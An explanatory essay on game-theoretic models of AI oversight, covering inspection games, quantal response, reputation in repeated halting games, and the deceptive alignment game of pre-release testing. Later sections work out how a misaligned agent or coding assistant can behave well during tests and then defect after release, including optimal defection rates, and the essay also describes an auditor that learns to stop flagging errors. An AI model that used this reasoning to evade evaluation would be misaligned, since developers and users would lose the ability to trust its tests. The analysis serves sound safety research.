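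The researchers used these scores to choose the models' rewards and penalties, rather than training the models on the scores directly. A controller chose one of eight sets of rewards and penalties, used it to train the solver for 75 steps and the auditor for 75 steps, and measured the resulting score. It repeated this 80 times, favouring sets that had recently done well while still trying others. On 200 tasks kept out of training, the share of wrong answers among all attempts and refusals fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With either of two fixed sets of rewards, or when the researchers trained the solver alone, the final share was between 59.8% and 62.2%.

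Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. To check whether it declined the right tasks, the researchers forced it to answer all of them. It failed on 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. But on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of newer programming problems, it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the solver trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, and its overall score was lower than the untrained model's.

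One of the fixed sets of rewards led to the failure that inspection-game models predict. Partway through that run, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time, and uncaught errors accumulated. Agarwal and colleagues say this happened because auditing was no longer worthwhile once the solver had become more reliable. That is hard to reconcile with the solver's answers on held-out tasks, which were still wrong about 60% of the time. Another possible cause is that an invalid test lost the auditor 2 while a successful catch gained it only 1, so a weak auditor may have done best by staying silent.

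The experiment doesn't test how penalties affect honesty. The controller's final estimates differed by less than 0.02 across its eight sets of rewards, one of which had much harsher penalties for the solver, and the researchers did only one training run of each kind.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard against silent auditors, in which a judge reviews a random share of the answers that the auditor didn't flag. The judge works like an overseer that commits to a checking rate. With the release game's payoffs and a judge that never errs, reviewing slightly more than 20% of these answers would deter the solver even if the auditor never flagged anything. Raising the loss from 4 to 9 would reduce the required share to slightly more than 10%, so here the higher penalty does save effort without encouraging departures.

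### Can quantal response fail a test?

A good fit supports a model only if the model could have fitted badly. Haile and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the random errors, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any finite simultaneous-move game, provided every action sometimes occurs. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, or if the errors for all actions must follow the same distribution but may depend on one another.

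A small example built by their method shows how easy this is. Suppose an agent loses 4 whenever it departs, yet departs nine times out of ten. Let its estimate of the payoff from departing be 5 too high with probability 0.9 and 45 too low with probability 0.1. These errors average zero, because 0.9 × 5 = 0.1 × 45. Nine times out of ten, the agent thinks departing is worth −4 + 5 = 1, so it departs. The model therefore fits a 90% rate of a harmful action as if it were honest error.

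The objection applies to tests of the theory that rely on fit in a single game, however many times people play it. As Haile and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't refute the idea that players make payoff-related errors. They also point out that the usual logit assumptions do rule out some behaviours. The logit model allows only a thin set of behaviours in games with three or more actions, though it may rule out very little in a symmetric game with two. They suggest working out, before looking at the data, how much the chosen model could have accommodated.

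A stronger test holds the error distribution fixed and changes the game. A researcher could estimate the precision when the agent's loss is 4, then use it without further adjustment to predict behaviour when the loss is 9. If the estimate were 10, the logit model would predict that departures fall from 0.093% to 0.084% and checks from 34% to 17%. Two earlier studies that Haile and colleagues cite show that such restrictions matter. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found in 2000 that a single precision for both players didn't fit their games, and proposed separate ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected identically distributed errors in a 2003 study and restored the fit by adding risk aversion.

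Defenders of the theory have replied by restricting the choice probabilities themselves. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* describes "regular" responses, in which every action has some chance of being chosen, small changes in payoffs cause small changes in behaviour, an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. It uses an asymmetric game of matching pennies to show that these axioms strongly limit which data fit the theory, even without an assumed formula for the choice probabilities. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* adds requirements that treat players and actions alike, and works out the predictions for almost all games with two players and two actions. These requirements narrow the predictions further but still allow more than the logit formula does.

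In the release game, the regularity axioms imply that the overseer checks at least one release in five. If it checked fewer, departing would be the agent's better choice, so the agent would depart more than half the time. Checking would then be the overseer's better choice, so it would check more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Data showing that the agent departs in 5% of releases and the overseer checks 10% would therefore refute every regular version of the theory, including logit.

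Those two figures fairly describe a complacent overseer, which is one of the main things a safety team would want to model. Modelling one with these payoffs requires changing the assumptions about both players. The agent has to expect more checks than the overseer makes, because otherwise it would depart more than half the time. The overseer has to either expect fewer departures than occur or have a fixed chance of forgetting to check.

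### Errors that occur together

Logit equilibrium assumes that the players' errors are independent. Zhao and colleagues relax this assumption with correlated quantal response equilibrium, which they propose for games between people and AI systems. It builds on correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, an imaginary mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player its action in that combination. The probabilities of the combinations must be such that no player can gain on average by disobeying a recommendation when the others obey.

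The new concept allows players to gain a little by disobeying recommendations. Each player has a slack for each action, which caps its expected gain from ignoring a recommendation of that action, weighted by how often the recommendation occurs. Many distributions usually satisfy these caps, and the prediction is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to making all combinations of actions equally likely. Each choice of slacks gives exactly one prediction. With no slack, it is an ordinary correlated equilibrium, and with very large slacks, all combinations are equally likely.

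To fit the model, Zhao and colleagues first divide all payoffs by the largest amount that any player could gain or lose by switching actions. They then try many sets of slacks, calculate the prediction for each, keep the set whose prediction has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed combinations, and refine it with a numerical search. The search can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so they start it from several places.

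| Players in the 12 games | Comparisons | Misfit, correlated model | Misfit, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| AI with AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People with AI (constructed) | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The AI players were six OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-5, which made 201,600 single decisions with no history or contact with the other player. No person played against an AI. Zhao and colleagues instead constructed the mixed cases by multiplying the frequencies of people's choices by those of the AI systems' choices, which makes the choices independent by definition. The logit model did better on these cases, as expected given that independence, so the result isn't evidence about whether people and AI systems err together.

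Haile and colleagues' objection has some force here, because in a game with two players and two actions, the full version has four slacks, while the frequencies of the four possible outcomes contain only three free numbers. The fairest comparison with the logit model uses the version with one slack for everyone, since logit also has one parameter. That version's misfit on the human data was 0.0072, against 0.0093 for logit, a smaller advantage than the headline figure of 0.0040 suggests. Zhao and colleagues also measured all the fits on the data they used to choose the parameters, so the fits don't show how well the models predict new data.

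A game with three players and three actions each is closer to the case of a developer, an agent and an overseer. In that game, the correlated model fitted better than the logit model in all 56 combinations of AI systems, with an average misfit of 0.50 against 0.63. But the misfit for AI play was large under both models, so neither captures well how these systems depart from equilibrium. In the 12 small games, the misfit was about 59 times as large as for people under the correlated model and about 26 times as large under the logit model.

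### Choosing to be noisy

A player may also adopt the logit rule deliberately. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* models a user who consults several AI systems whose providers have their own aims. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's. For example, several medical systems might each favour a different company's drugs, so that the biases cancel out across the market.

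Suppose one provider switched to conversing as a perfectly aligned system would, and the user would make nearly the same choices whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their gains isn't positive. That average nearly equals the user's gain, so the user can't be much worse off than with a perfectly aligned system.

This argument can fail if the user always takes the action that looks best. If two actions are worth 0.500 and 0.501, an estimate that is off by 0.002 can reverse the choice, so two providers that taught the user almost the same thing could lead to opposite decisions. Under the logit rule, small differences in the estimates cause only small differences in the choice probabilities.

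The rule loses a user with *n* actions at most ln(*n*)/λ per decision, where λ is the precision and payoffs run from 0 to 1. Lower precision makes the choices smoother but worse. Suppose there are two actions, and every system that behaves as an aligned one would lets the user estimate payoffs to within 0.001. At precision 100, the loss is at most 0.007, but the paper's bound on the allowance for differences between providers, exp(4λ × 0.001) − 1, is 0.49, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. At precision 13, both bounds are about 0.053, and their total is close to the lowest possible.

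The guarantee applies to the user's average payoff, so individual decisions can still go wrong. At precision 13, a user choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.2 would knowingly pick the worse one about 7% of the time.

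## How can a tiny chance of departure change a long game?

Most of the games so far were short. When the same parties meet many times, a doubt that would be too small to matter if they met only once can determine what they do in almost every meeting.

Game theorists usually solve a long game of known length by backward induction. They work out what the player at the last move would do, then what the player at the move before would do knowing that, and so on back to the start. Each prediction therefore depends on all the predictions about later moves.

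Robert Rosenthal's centipede game (1981) shows how a tiny chance of departure can change a long game. This version comes from *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. Two players start with pots of 40 cents and 10 cents. On their turn, a player can either end the game by taking the larger pot and leaving the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both pots.

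| Turn | Who moves | First player gets if the mover takes | Second player gets if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first player | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | second player | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | first player | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | second player | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| everyone passes | – | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At turn 4 the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so the second player takes. The first player therefore expects only 80 cents from passing at turn 3, and takes $1.60 instead. The same reasoning at turns 2 and 1 leads the first player to take 40 cents at once, although passing to the end would give each player 16 times as much.

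### An overseer with no reason to halt

Selten found a similar result in 1978, in a game about a chain store facing a series of local competitors. The same game can describe oversight. An agent works through a known number of stages and can comply or depart at each one. The overseer sees every departure, but only after the damage is done. The overseer can then halt the agent for the rest of that stage, which loses some useful work, or let it continue.

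| What happens at a stage | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| the agent complies | 0 | 2 |
| the agent departs and the overseer lets it carry on | 1/2 | 0 |
| the agent departs and the overseer halts it | −1/2 | −1 |

At the last stage the overseer lets a departure pass, because halting would reduce its payoff by 1 and there is no later stage to protect. The agent therefore departs. At the stage before, a halt can't change what will happen at the last stage, so the overseer lets a departure pass there too. By backward induction the agent departs at every stage, whether there are ten or 10,000, and the overseer gets nothing.

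Economists call this result the chain-store paradox because most people would expect the overseer to punish the first few departures to deter later ones. Rosenthal argued that the paradox came from assuming that everyone knows everyone's payoffs exactly, but he doubted that anyone could solve a more realistic version. Kreps and Wilson (1982) solved a simple version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*.

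### One strict overseer in a thousand

In oversight terms, Kreps and Wilson add the possibility that the overseer is strict, meaning that it prefers halting a departure to letting it pass and so always halts. The agent initially assigns probability *p* to the overseer being strict. The overseer knows whether it is strict, and everyone sees all past moves.

Let *b* be the agent's gain from an unpunished departure, scaled so that the gain and the loss from a halt add up to 1. Here *b* is 1/2. With the release game's payoffs of 1 and −4, *b* would be 1/5. The agent gains on average by departing whenever the chance of a halt is below *b*.

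With one stage left, only a strict overseer would halt, so the agent departs if *p* is below *b*.

With two stages left, an ordinary overseer may gain by halting, because an agent that thinks it faces a strict overseer will comply at the last stage. If *p* is already above *b*, the ordinary overseer halts any departure, losing 1 now but getting 2 at the last stage. The agent expects this and complies.

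If *p* is below *b*, the ordinary overseer in equilibrium halts just often enough that a halt raises the agent's estimate to exactly *b*. If it planned to halt every time, the agent would learn nothing from a halt and would depart at the last stage anyway, so the overseer would lose 1 and gain nothing. If it planned never to halt, a single halt would convince the agent that it was strict and make the agent comply, so it would do better to halt. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is *p* divided by the total probability of a halt, so that total must be *p*/*b*. The agent departs if *p*/*b* is below *b*, that is, if *p* is below *b*².

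(An agent whose estimate is exactly *b* is indifferent at the last stage. It complies half the time in this example, so a halt gains the overseer an average of 1, which is what it loses.)

The same argument works at each earlier stage. With *n* stages left and *p* below *b*^(*n*−1), the total probability of a halt is *p*/*b*^(*n*−1). The agent therefore departs only if *p* is below *b*^*n*.

| Stages left | Chance of a strict overseer needed to deter, *b* = 1/2 | The same, *b* = 1/5 |
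|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.00001% |

Kreps and Wilson write that a chance of one in 1,000 keeps the other player out if more than ten stages remain. By their formula, ten stages are enough when *b* is 1/2, because the threshold with ten stages remaining is 1/1,024.

Suppose there are 100 stages and one overseer in 1,000 is strict. The agent complies for the first 91 stages. With nine left, the threshold is 1/512, which is above the agent's estimate of 1/1,000 that the overseer is strict, so the agent departs. The probability of a halt is 0.001 × 256, or about 26%. If the overseer doesn't halt, the agent knows that the overseer is ordinary and departs at every remaining stage. If the overseer halts, the agent's estimate rises to 1/256 and the agent is indifferent about departing again. By Kreps and Wilson's formula,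 an ordinary overseer expects a payoff of 182 over the whole game, compared with zero if the agent were certain that the overseer was ordinary.

In a game of fixed length, a small enough chance that the overseer is strict has no effect. For example, a one-in-a-million chance doesn't deter an agent with ten stages left. A modeller who lets the chance shrink to zero in such a game therefore gets the chain-store paradox. But if the chance stays fixed, however small, and the game is long enough, the agent complies at all but the last few stages.

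### What the reputation depends on

In this equilibrium, if the overseer lets the agent off once, the agent concludes permanently that the overseer is ordinary. Kreps and Wilson concede that they "loaded the deck" here, since there is more reason to protect a reputation that is so easily lost.

Kreps and Wilson also had to rule out some odd beliefs. Suppose two stages are left, *b* is 1/2, and the overseer is strict with probability 2/3. In one sequential equilibrium the agent departs, both types of overseer let it pass, and the agent then complies at the last stage. Neither type halts, because after a halt the agent would lower its estimate that the overseer is strict to 1/4 and depart again. Kreps and Wilson reject this equilibrium because a strict overseer should be at least as likely to halt as an ordinary one. With that restriction, the behaviour players should expect to see is unique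 for almost every value of *p*.

The overseer also has to care about the future. An ordinary overseer with these payoffs lets the first departure pass if it values each stage at less than a third as much as the one before, and the agent is then deterred only if *p* is above *b*. A contractor who expects to leave next month might well behave this way.

It makes no difference whether the overseer faces one agent throughout or a new one at each stage, provided each agent sees what happened earlier and the overseer is certain of the agent's payoffs.

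An agent can have a reputation too. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the agent may be a type that gains from departing even when the overseer halts it. An ordinary agent can imitate that type by continuing to depart while the overseer keeps halting it, until one side gives in. Each ordinary player accepts a small loss every round in the hope that the other will stop first.

Kreps and Wilson solved a version in which the players can act at any moment. With the payoffs above, neither ordinary player expects to gain anything if the probability that the agent is stubborn equals the square root of the probability that the overseer is strict. Suppose the overseer has a 1% chance of being strict. If the agent has a 1% chance of being stubborn, an ordinary overseer expects 90% of what full compliance would give it. If the agent's chance is 10%, an ordinary overseer expects nothing. If it is 20%,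 an ordinary agent expects 75% of what it would get by departing unpunished throughout. The possibility of being strict therefore protects an ordinary overseer much less when the agent might be stubborn.

### Why independent slips don't have this effect

Now suppose there are no strict overseers, but an ordinary one halts by mistake once in 1,000 departures, independently at each stage. At the last stage the chance of a halt is 0.1%, far below the 50% needed to deter the agent, so the agent departs. Halting at an earlier stage doesn't change that chance, so the overseer has no reason to halt on purpose, and the agent departs at every stage.

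An ordinary overseer can gain by imitating a strict one, because a strict overseer that halts today will also halt tomorrow. It would gain nothing by imitating a random lapse, because the agent doesn't expect the lapse to happen again.

Slips can also weaken a reputation that rests on types. Suppose both types intend to halt every departure, but each misses some at the same rate. The agent then learns nothing about the overseer's type from a missed departure. If the agent's behaviour depends only on its estimate of *p*, an ordinary overseer would do better to let departures pass on purpose and pass them off as slips. So it can't be an equilibrium for both types to plan to halt every departure. In equilibrium, the ordinary overseer has to let some pass deliberately, often enough for the agent to treat a missed departure as evidence that the overseer is ordinary.

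### Cooperation in a repeated dilemma

A rare type can also support cooperation between equals. Suppose a developer and an overseer decide at every release whether to share their full incident records. If both share, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one shares, the one who shares gets −1 and the other gets 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because withholding is better whatever the other does, yet both do better if both share than if neither does. If the number of releases is known, backward induction predicts that neither ever shares.

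*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) gives one player a small probability δ of being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose the overseer may be this type. If an ordinary overseer withholds just after the developer has shared, it reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat. Both then withhold until the end, so the overseer gains at most 1.5. If the overseer shares instead, the developer still thinks tit-for-tat possible. The developer could share until the overseer first withholds, which would be worth at least δ*n* − 1 over *n* remaining releases, so the developer's expected payoff must grow with *n*. The ordinary overseer's expected payoff must grow too, because it could get nearly as much as the developer by playing tit-for-tat. With enough releases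 left, the ordinary overseer therefore plays tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of stages at which anyone withholds has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With these payoffs, in equilibria that can't be improved for one player without harming the other, nobody withholds while more than 3 + 7/δ releases remain. That threshold is 73 releases if δ is 10%, but about 7,000 if δ is 0.1%. In the halting game, a 0.1% chance was enough with ten stages left.

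The limit is loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. Even when δ is 1, it allows withholding during the last ten releases, although a player sure of facing tit-for-tat would withhold only at the last. But their proof doesn't support the idea that a one-in-a-thousand doubt sustains cooperation in a game of moderate length.

The outcome also depends on the kind of doubt. If the developer might enjoy mutual sharing, and everyone knows that the overseer doesn't, neither ever shares in any sequential equilibrium. If each might enjoy it, they can share until near the end, but they might also never share.

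Sharing can survive even when the developer knows that the overseer isn't a tit-for-tat player, as long as the overseer isn't sure that the developer knows. The overseer keeps up the pretence in case it works, and the developer plays along because it benefits. Backward induction needs common knowledge of the facts of the game, including its length. Common knowledge means that each player knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of stages also makes cooperation possible.

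### What people do in the centipede game

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) tested whether people follow backward induction. The 138 players were students at Caltech and Pasadena City College who played for cash, and nobody met the same opponent twice. According to EconPort, a teaching site on experimental economics, the first player took the money immediately in 7% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 15% of the games with higher stakes. Engineering & Science reports that only one player took the money at every opportunity, while nine passed every time.

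McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a reputation model. If a few players are altruists who always pass, selfish players may pass early on to look like them. With the pots in the table, a selfish player who passes at any turn before the last gets half as much as by taking if the opponent then takes, and can get four times as much if the opponent passes. Passing is therefore better if the opponent passes with probability above 1/7. By the same steps as in the halting game, the first player should pass at turn 1 of the four-move game if more than one opponent in 49 is an altruist. In the six-move game, one in 343 is enough. If all opponents were selfish but sometimes passed by accident, independently each time, the accident rate would have to be above one in seven in both games for passing to be better.

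The altruist model, with random errors added, fitted these results well. McKelvey, Palfrey and their student Mark Fey then ran a version in which the two pots start equal and every pass moves a quarter of one pot into the other, so the total never grows. An altruist has no reason to pass in this game, so the model predicts that the first player will take immediately. But more than half the games went past the first move, although all ended early.

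A quantal response model, in which players make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, fitted both sets of experiments without assuming that any players were altruists. The model allows some players to be more error-prone than others, so a player may pass hoping the opponent is careless. Because this carelessness is a lasting trait, the model's fit is not evidence that independent slips at each turn would be enough to explain the results. The errors were also common, unlike the one-in-a-thousand chances in the halting game.

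Other tests are more favourable to the reputation explanation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller directly tested the model of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found that play moved somewhat faster towards taking immediately.

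### Choosing the type chooses the answer

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeller could get any result by choosing the right small doubt, and wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version of this claim. For two-player games, it covers any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the least the other could hold them to. For any probability of a "crazy" type, however small, a modeller can design the type so that a long enough repeated game has a sequential equilibrium with almost exactly those payoffs. With more than two players, the result needs an extra condition on the payoffs.

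If the strict overseer in the halting game is replaced with one that halts departures except at every third stage, an ordinary overseer can gain by imitating this pattern. The agent then departs at every third stage and, if *p* is 0.1%, complies at the others as long as at least ten of those other stages remain. A modeller who starts with this type of overseer will predict that agents break the protocol a third of the time, and the mathematics is as sound as Kreps and Wilson's.

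Fudenberg and Maskin don't dismiss the approach. A modeller can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking whether the type behind it is plausible. An overseer that halts every departure is much more plausible than one that does nothing at every third stage, since many organisations have rules of the first kind.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, raise a broader problem that also affects the trembling-hand and sequential equilibria of the earlier sections. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players in which they, too, play only rationalizable actions. Games often have many rationalizable actions, and refinements exist to narrow them down. Weinstein and Yildiz show that, for any rationalizable action, an arbitrarily small change in a player's beliefs,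 including beliefs about what others believe, can make it the only rationalizable one. A prediction survives every such change only if it holds for all rationalizable strategies, and the modeller could have made that prediction without any refinement.

In the alarm game, an overseer that is sure the agent will comply loses nothing by planning to sleep through alarms, so that plan is rationalizable. Trembling-hand perfection rules it out, but some tiny change in beliefs makes it the only rationalizable plan. Longer games have the same problem. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that in infinitely repeated games, for any feasible payoffs of the kind Fudenberg and Maskin considered, some small change in beliefs makes them the only rationalizable ones.

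### What survives

Weinstein and Yildiz's result assumes that the modeller is willing to doubt everything about the payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers this unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, a safety team may not know an agent's aims but does know whether its own staff would rather halt a runaway agent than let it continue. The more such facts the players share, the fewer strange beliefs a prediction has to hold under.

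Some predictions don't depend on refinement or reputation. If an automatic system halts every departure in the game above, the agent gets −1/2 by departing and 0 by complying, so it complies whatever it believes about the overseer's motives. It still complies if it thinks the system might fail, as long as it puts the chance of failure below one half.

A team that can't automate every halt can automate some, so that the strict type exists in practice and isn't only an assumption. Suppose one deployment in 100 has an automatic halt, and agents know the proportion but not which deployments have it. With *b* equal to 1/2, this would deter agents while seven or more stages remain, provided that the human overseers in the other 99 care enough about later stages to halt any departure.

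The last six stages would still be exposed. A larger loss for a halted agent would reduce that number. With the release game's *b* of 1/5, only the last two would be exposed.

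## What happens to a model of testing before release when someone slips?

In the halting game the agent always knew which stage it had reached. A developer that tests an agent before release has reason to hide the stage, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Kovařík and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode.

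Chen and colleagues study this problem in what they call the deceptive alignment game. A developer faces an agent that is either aligned or misaligned, and only the agent knows which. If released, the agent performs one task, in which it takes a good or bad action.

| Outcome | Developer and aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| no release | 0 | 0 |
| release, good action | *G* | −1 |
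| release, bad action | −1 | *R* |

The developer gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. The misaligned agent gains *R* from the bad action. As a worst case, Chen and colleagues assume that the misaligned agent would rather stay unreleased than take the good action.

Before deciding, the developer can run tests that imitate the task but have no payoffs. If the agent can tell a test from the real task, both types of agent behave well in every test and then follow their own preferences in the real task, so the developer learns nothing from the tests.

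If the tests and the real task look identical, and the agent remembers nothing from one to the next, it has to take the good action with the same probability *q* every time. Chen and colleagues consider this setup natural for software, since a developer can run identical copies of a system or reset it after each test. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats forgetting more generally, as something technology can allow a player to commit to.

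Under the strictest rule, the developer releases an agent only if it took the good action in all *N* tests. An aligned agent always passes. A misaligned agent that always takes the bad action is never released, and one that always takes the good action is released but then receives −1. If it takes the good action with probability *q* each time, it passes with probability *q*^*N* and then receives *R* − (*R* + 1)*q* on average. The product of its chance of passing and its average payoff after release is highest at *q* = *NR*/((*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)).

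The table applies this formula with invented values: *R* = 4, *G* = 0.1, and half of all agents misaligned.

| Tests | Misaligned agent takes the good action | Misaligned agent passes every test | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | −0.062 |
| 3 | 60% | 22% | 0.013 |
| 10 | 73% | 4% | 0.046 |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.050 |

A developer that could see each agent's type and released only the aligned ones would get 0.05, so running 20 tests is nearly as good as knowing the type. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. There is also a disciplining effect, since a misaligned agent that is released takes the good action about three times in four. It never does so more often than *R*/(*R* + 1), or 80% here, because above that rate release would have negative value for it.

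### Why a forgetful agent needs its own equilibrium

The agent in the deceptive alignment game can reach the same information set several times in one play without knowing it. Game theorists call this extreme form of imperfect recall absentmindedness.

A player with perfect recall can randomise once, by drawing a complete plan at the start, or separately at each decision, with the same results. An absentminded player can only randomise separately, because it can't remember what it drew. According to *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), this can leave a game without any Nash equilibrium. Suppose a player has to call heads or tails twice and forgets the first call. It loses if the opponent guesses the call or if the two calls differ, and otherwise wins. A fixed call loses to an opponent who expects it, but tossing a coin before each call produces two different calls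 half the time. Whatever the opponent does, the player's best reply is a fixed call. The opponent's best reply is to guess that call, and the player then does better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

Trembling-hand perfect and sequential equilibria are kinds of Nash equilibrium, so they may not exist either. Chen and colleagues therefore use a multiselves equilibrium, which exists in every finite game of this sort. This concept treats the player at each decision as a separate self that assumes its other selves will follow the planned strategy, much as in Selten's agent normal form. Every Nash equilibrium is also a multiselves equilibrium, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains, but some multiselves equilibria are far worse for the player than its best plan.

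*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small testing problem in which a misaligned agent gets 10 for the bad action after release and 1 for the good one. The developer runs a test with probability 0.8, runs a second with probability 0.8 if the agent passes, and stops at two. By a calculation from these numbers, the agent does best to take the good action about 55% of the time, which gives it an expected value of 2.43. Always taking the bad action gives it only 2. But if the agent plans to do that, behaving well just once would gain it 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 from the chance that this is a test, and lose it 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from the chance that it is real. The worse plan is therefore also an equilibrium, because the agent can't do better by changing a single decision.

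When Chen and colleagues study how an agent responds to a fixed release rule, they avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent follows its best overall plan. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), that plan is always among the equilibria for a single player.

Finding the best plan is hard in large games. Tewolde and colleagues extended the testing problem to several scenarios and several rounds of use, so an agent may behave well in one scenario because it hopes to misbehave in another. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on testing problems with more than about 100,000 positions. Regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, solved one with about four million positions in roughly ten minutes. Regret matching guarantees only a strategy that no single self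 wants to change, but it found the best plan in every listed case where that plan was known.

### Can the developer keep its word?

The developer's release rule may be a promise that it would later prefer to break. Whether this matters depends on *R* and *G*.

If *R* is at most 1/*G*, as with the values above, a misaligned agent is never worth releasing. With enough tests, the developer then wants to follow the rule "release only after a perfect record" even without having promised to, because a bad action proves that the agent is misaligned and an agent with a perfect record is almost certainly aligned.

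When *R* is 20, the misaligned agent values release so highly that it will take the good action up to 20/21 of the time, or about 95%. At that rate, the developer gains from releasing it. A developer that can commit runs many tests and sets the pass mark slightly below that rate. The misaligned agent behaves just well enough to pass, and the developer's average payoff approaches 0.074, more than it would get by releasing only the aligned agents.

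This plan fails if the developer can't commit to it. A developer that knows the agent behaves well 95% of the time will release it whatever the test record, so the agent has no reason to behave well. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues find, the misaligned agent takes the good action with probability 1/(*G* + 1), or 91%, which makes the developer indifferent between releasing it and not. With these values, 21 tests are enough, and the developer's payoff is 0.05.

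An agent with perfect recall can still be uncertain whether it is being tested if the developer randomises the number of tests. Suppose the developer draws a number from 0 to 99, all equally likely, and releases the agent after that many perfect tests. When *R* is 4, a misaligned agent takes the bad action immediately, and the developer catches it 99 times in 100. But one time in 100 the developer has to release an untested agent, and half of untested agents are misaligned.

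A developer that can't commit would refuse to do that. The same problem arises at the last point where a release is possible, since the misaligned agent knows it is no longer in a test and takes the bad action. It will have passed every earlier test, so the developer has learned nothing from them. Chen and colleagues prove that tests are then useless in every equilibrium and the developer can only release blindly or not at all.

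These are the developer's best average payoffs with many tests, when *G* is 0.1 and half of all agents are misaligned.

| | *R* = 4 | *R* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| commitment, agent forgets | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| commitment, agent remembers | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| no commitment, agent forgets | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| no commitment, agent remembers | 0 | 0 |

An undated talk abstract on OxTalks, Oxford's seminar listing, appears to describe a later version of this work. It adds that a developer that can commit to a strategy in advance can do better than one that knows the agent's type after a finite number of tests.

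Commitment doesn't always make evaluation useful. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a designer commits to permissions that depend on an evaluation. Agents can hide abilities but can't fake ones they lack. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's abilities and aims. If they are more biased, the evaluation doesn't help, and the best policy is to give every agent the same permissions.

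### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a company that has built a coding assistant. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none of them reveals a security vulnerability. After release, it will use the assistant 10,000 times.

Someone arguing informally for safety might assume that a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code in a fixed 1% of cases. Such an assistant would have about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so after a perfect record, the odds that the assistant was misaligned would be less than one in 20,000.

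A strategic assistant chooses how often to defect. Suppose it gets 1 for each vulnerability it introduces in real use and 0 otherwise, and can't tell tests from real use. If it defects on a share *p* of inputs, its average payoff is 10,000*p* × (1 − *p*)^1000, which is highest when *p* is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and introduces about ten vulnerabilities if it passes. That averages 3.7 vulnerabilities for each misaligned assistant tested. In this case, a perfect test record lowers the probability that an assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%.

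Unlike the misaligned agent in Chen and colleagues' main model, the assistant loses nothing by writing secure code after release, so extra tests make it defect less often without making it any easier to catch. With 10,000 tests, it would defect on about one in 10,000 inputs and still pass 37% of the time, but it would cause only one fault after passing.

The result also depends on the assistant getting exactly zero for secure code it writes in real use. If it got even 0.001 for each piece, Kovařík and colleagues' formula implies that it would never defect, because a release would be too valuable to risk.

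### Releasing an agent that failed

Neither paper includes a developer that breaks its own release rule by accident. The following calculations add slips to their models.

Suppose the company releases an assistant that has failed with probability *s*, for example because someone uploads the wrong version. The misaligned assistant's average payoff becomes

10,000*p* × [(1 − *p*)^1000 + *s*(1 − (1 − *p*)^1000)].

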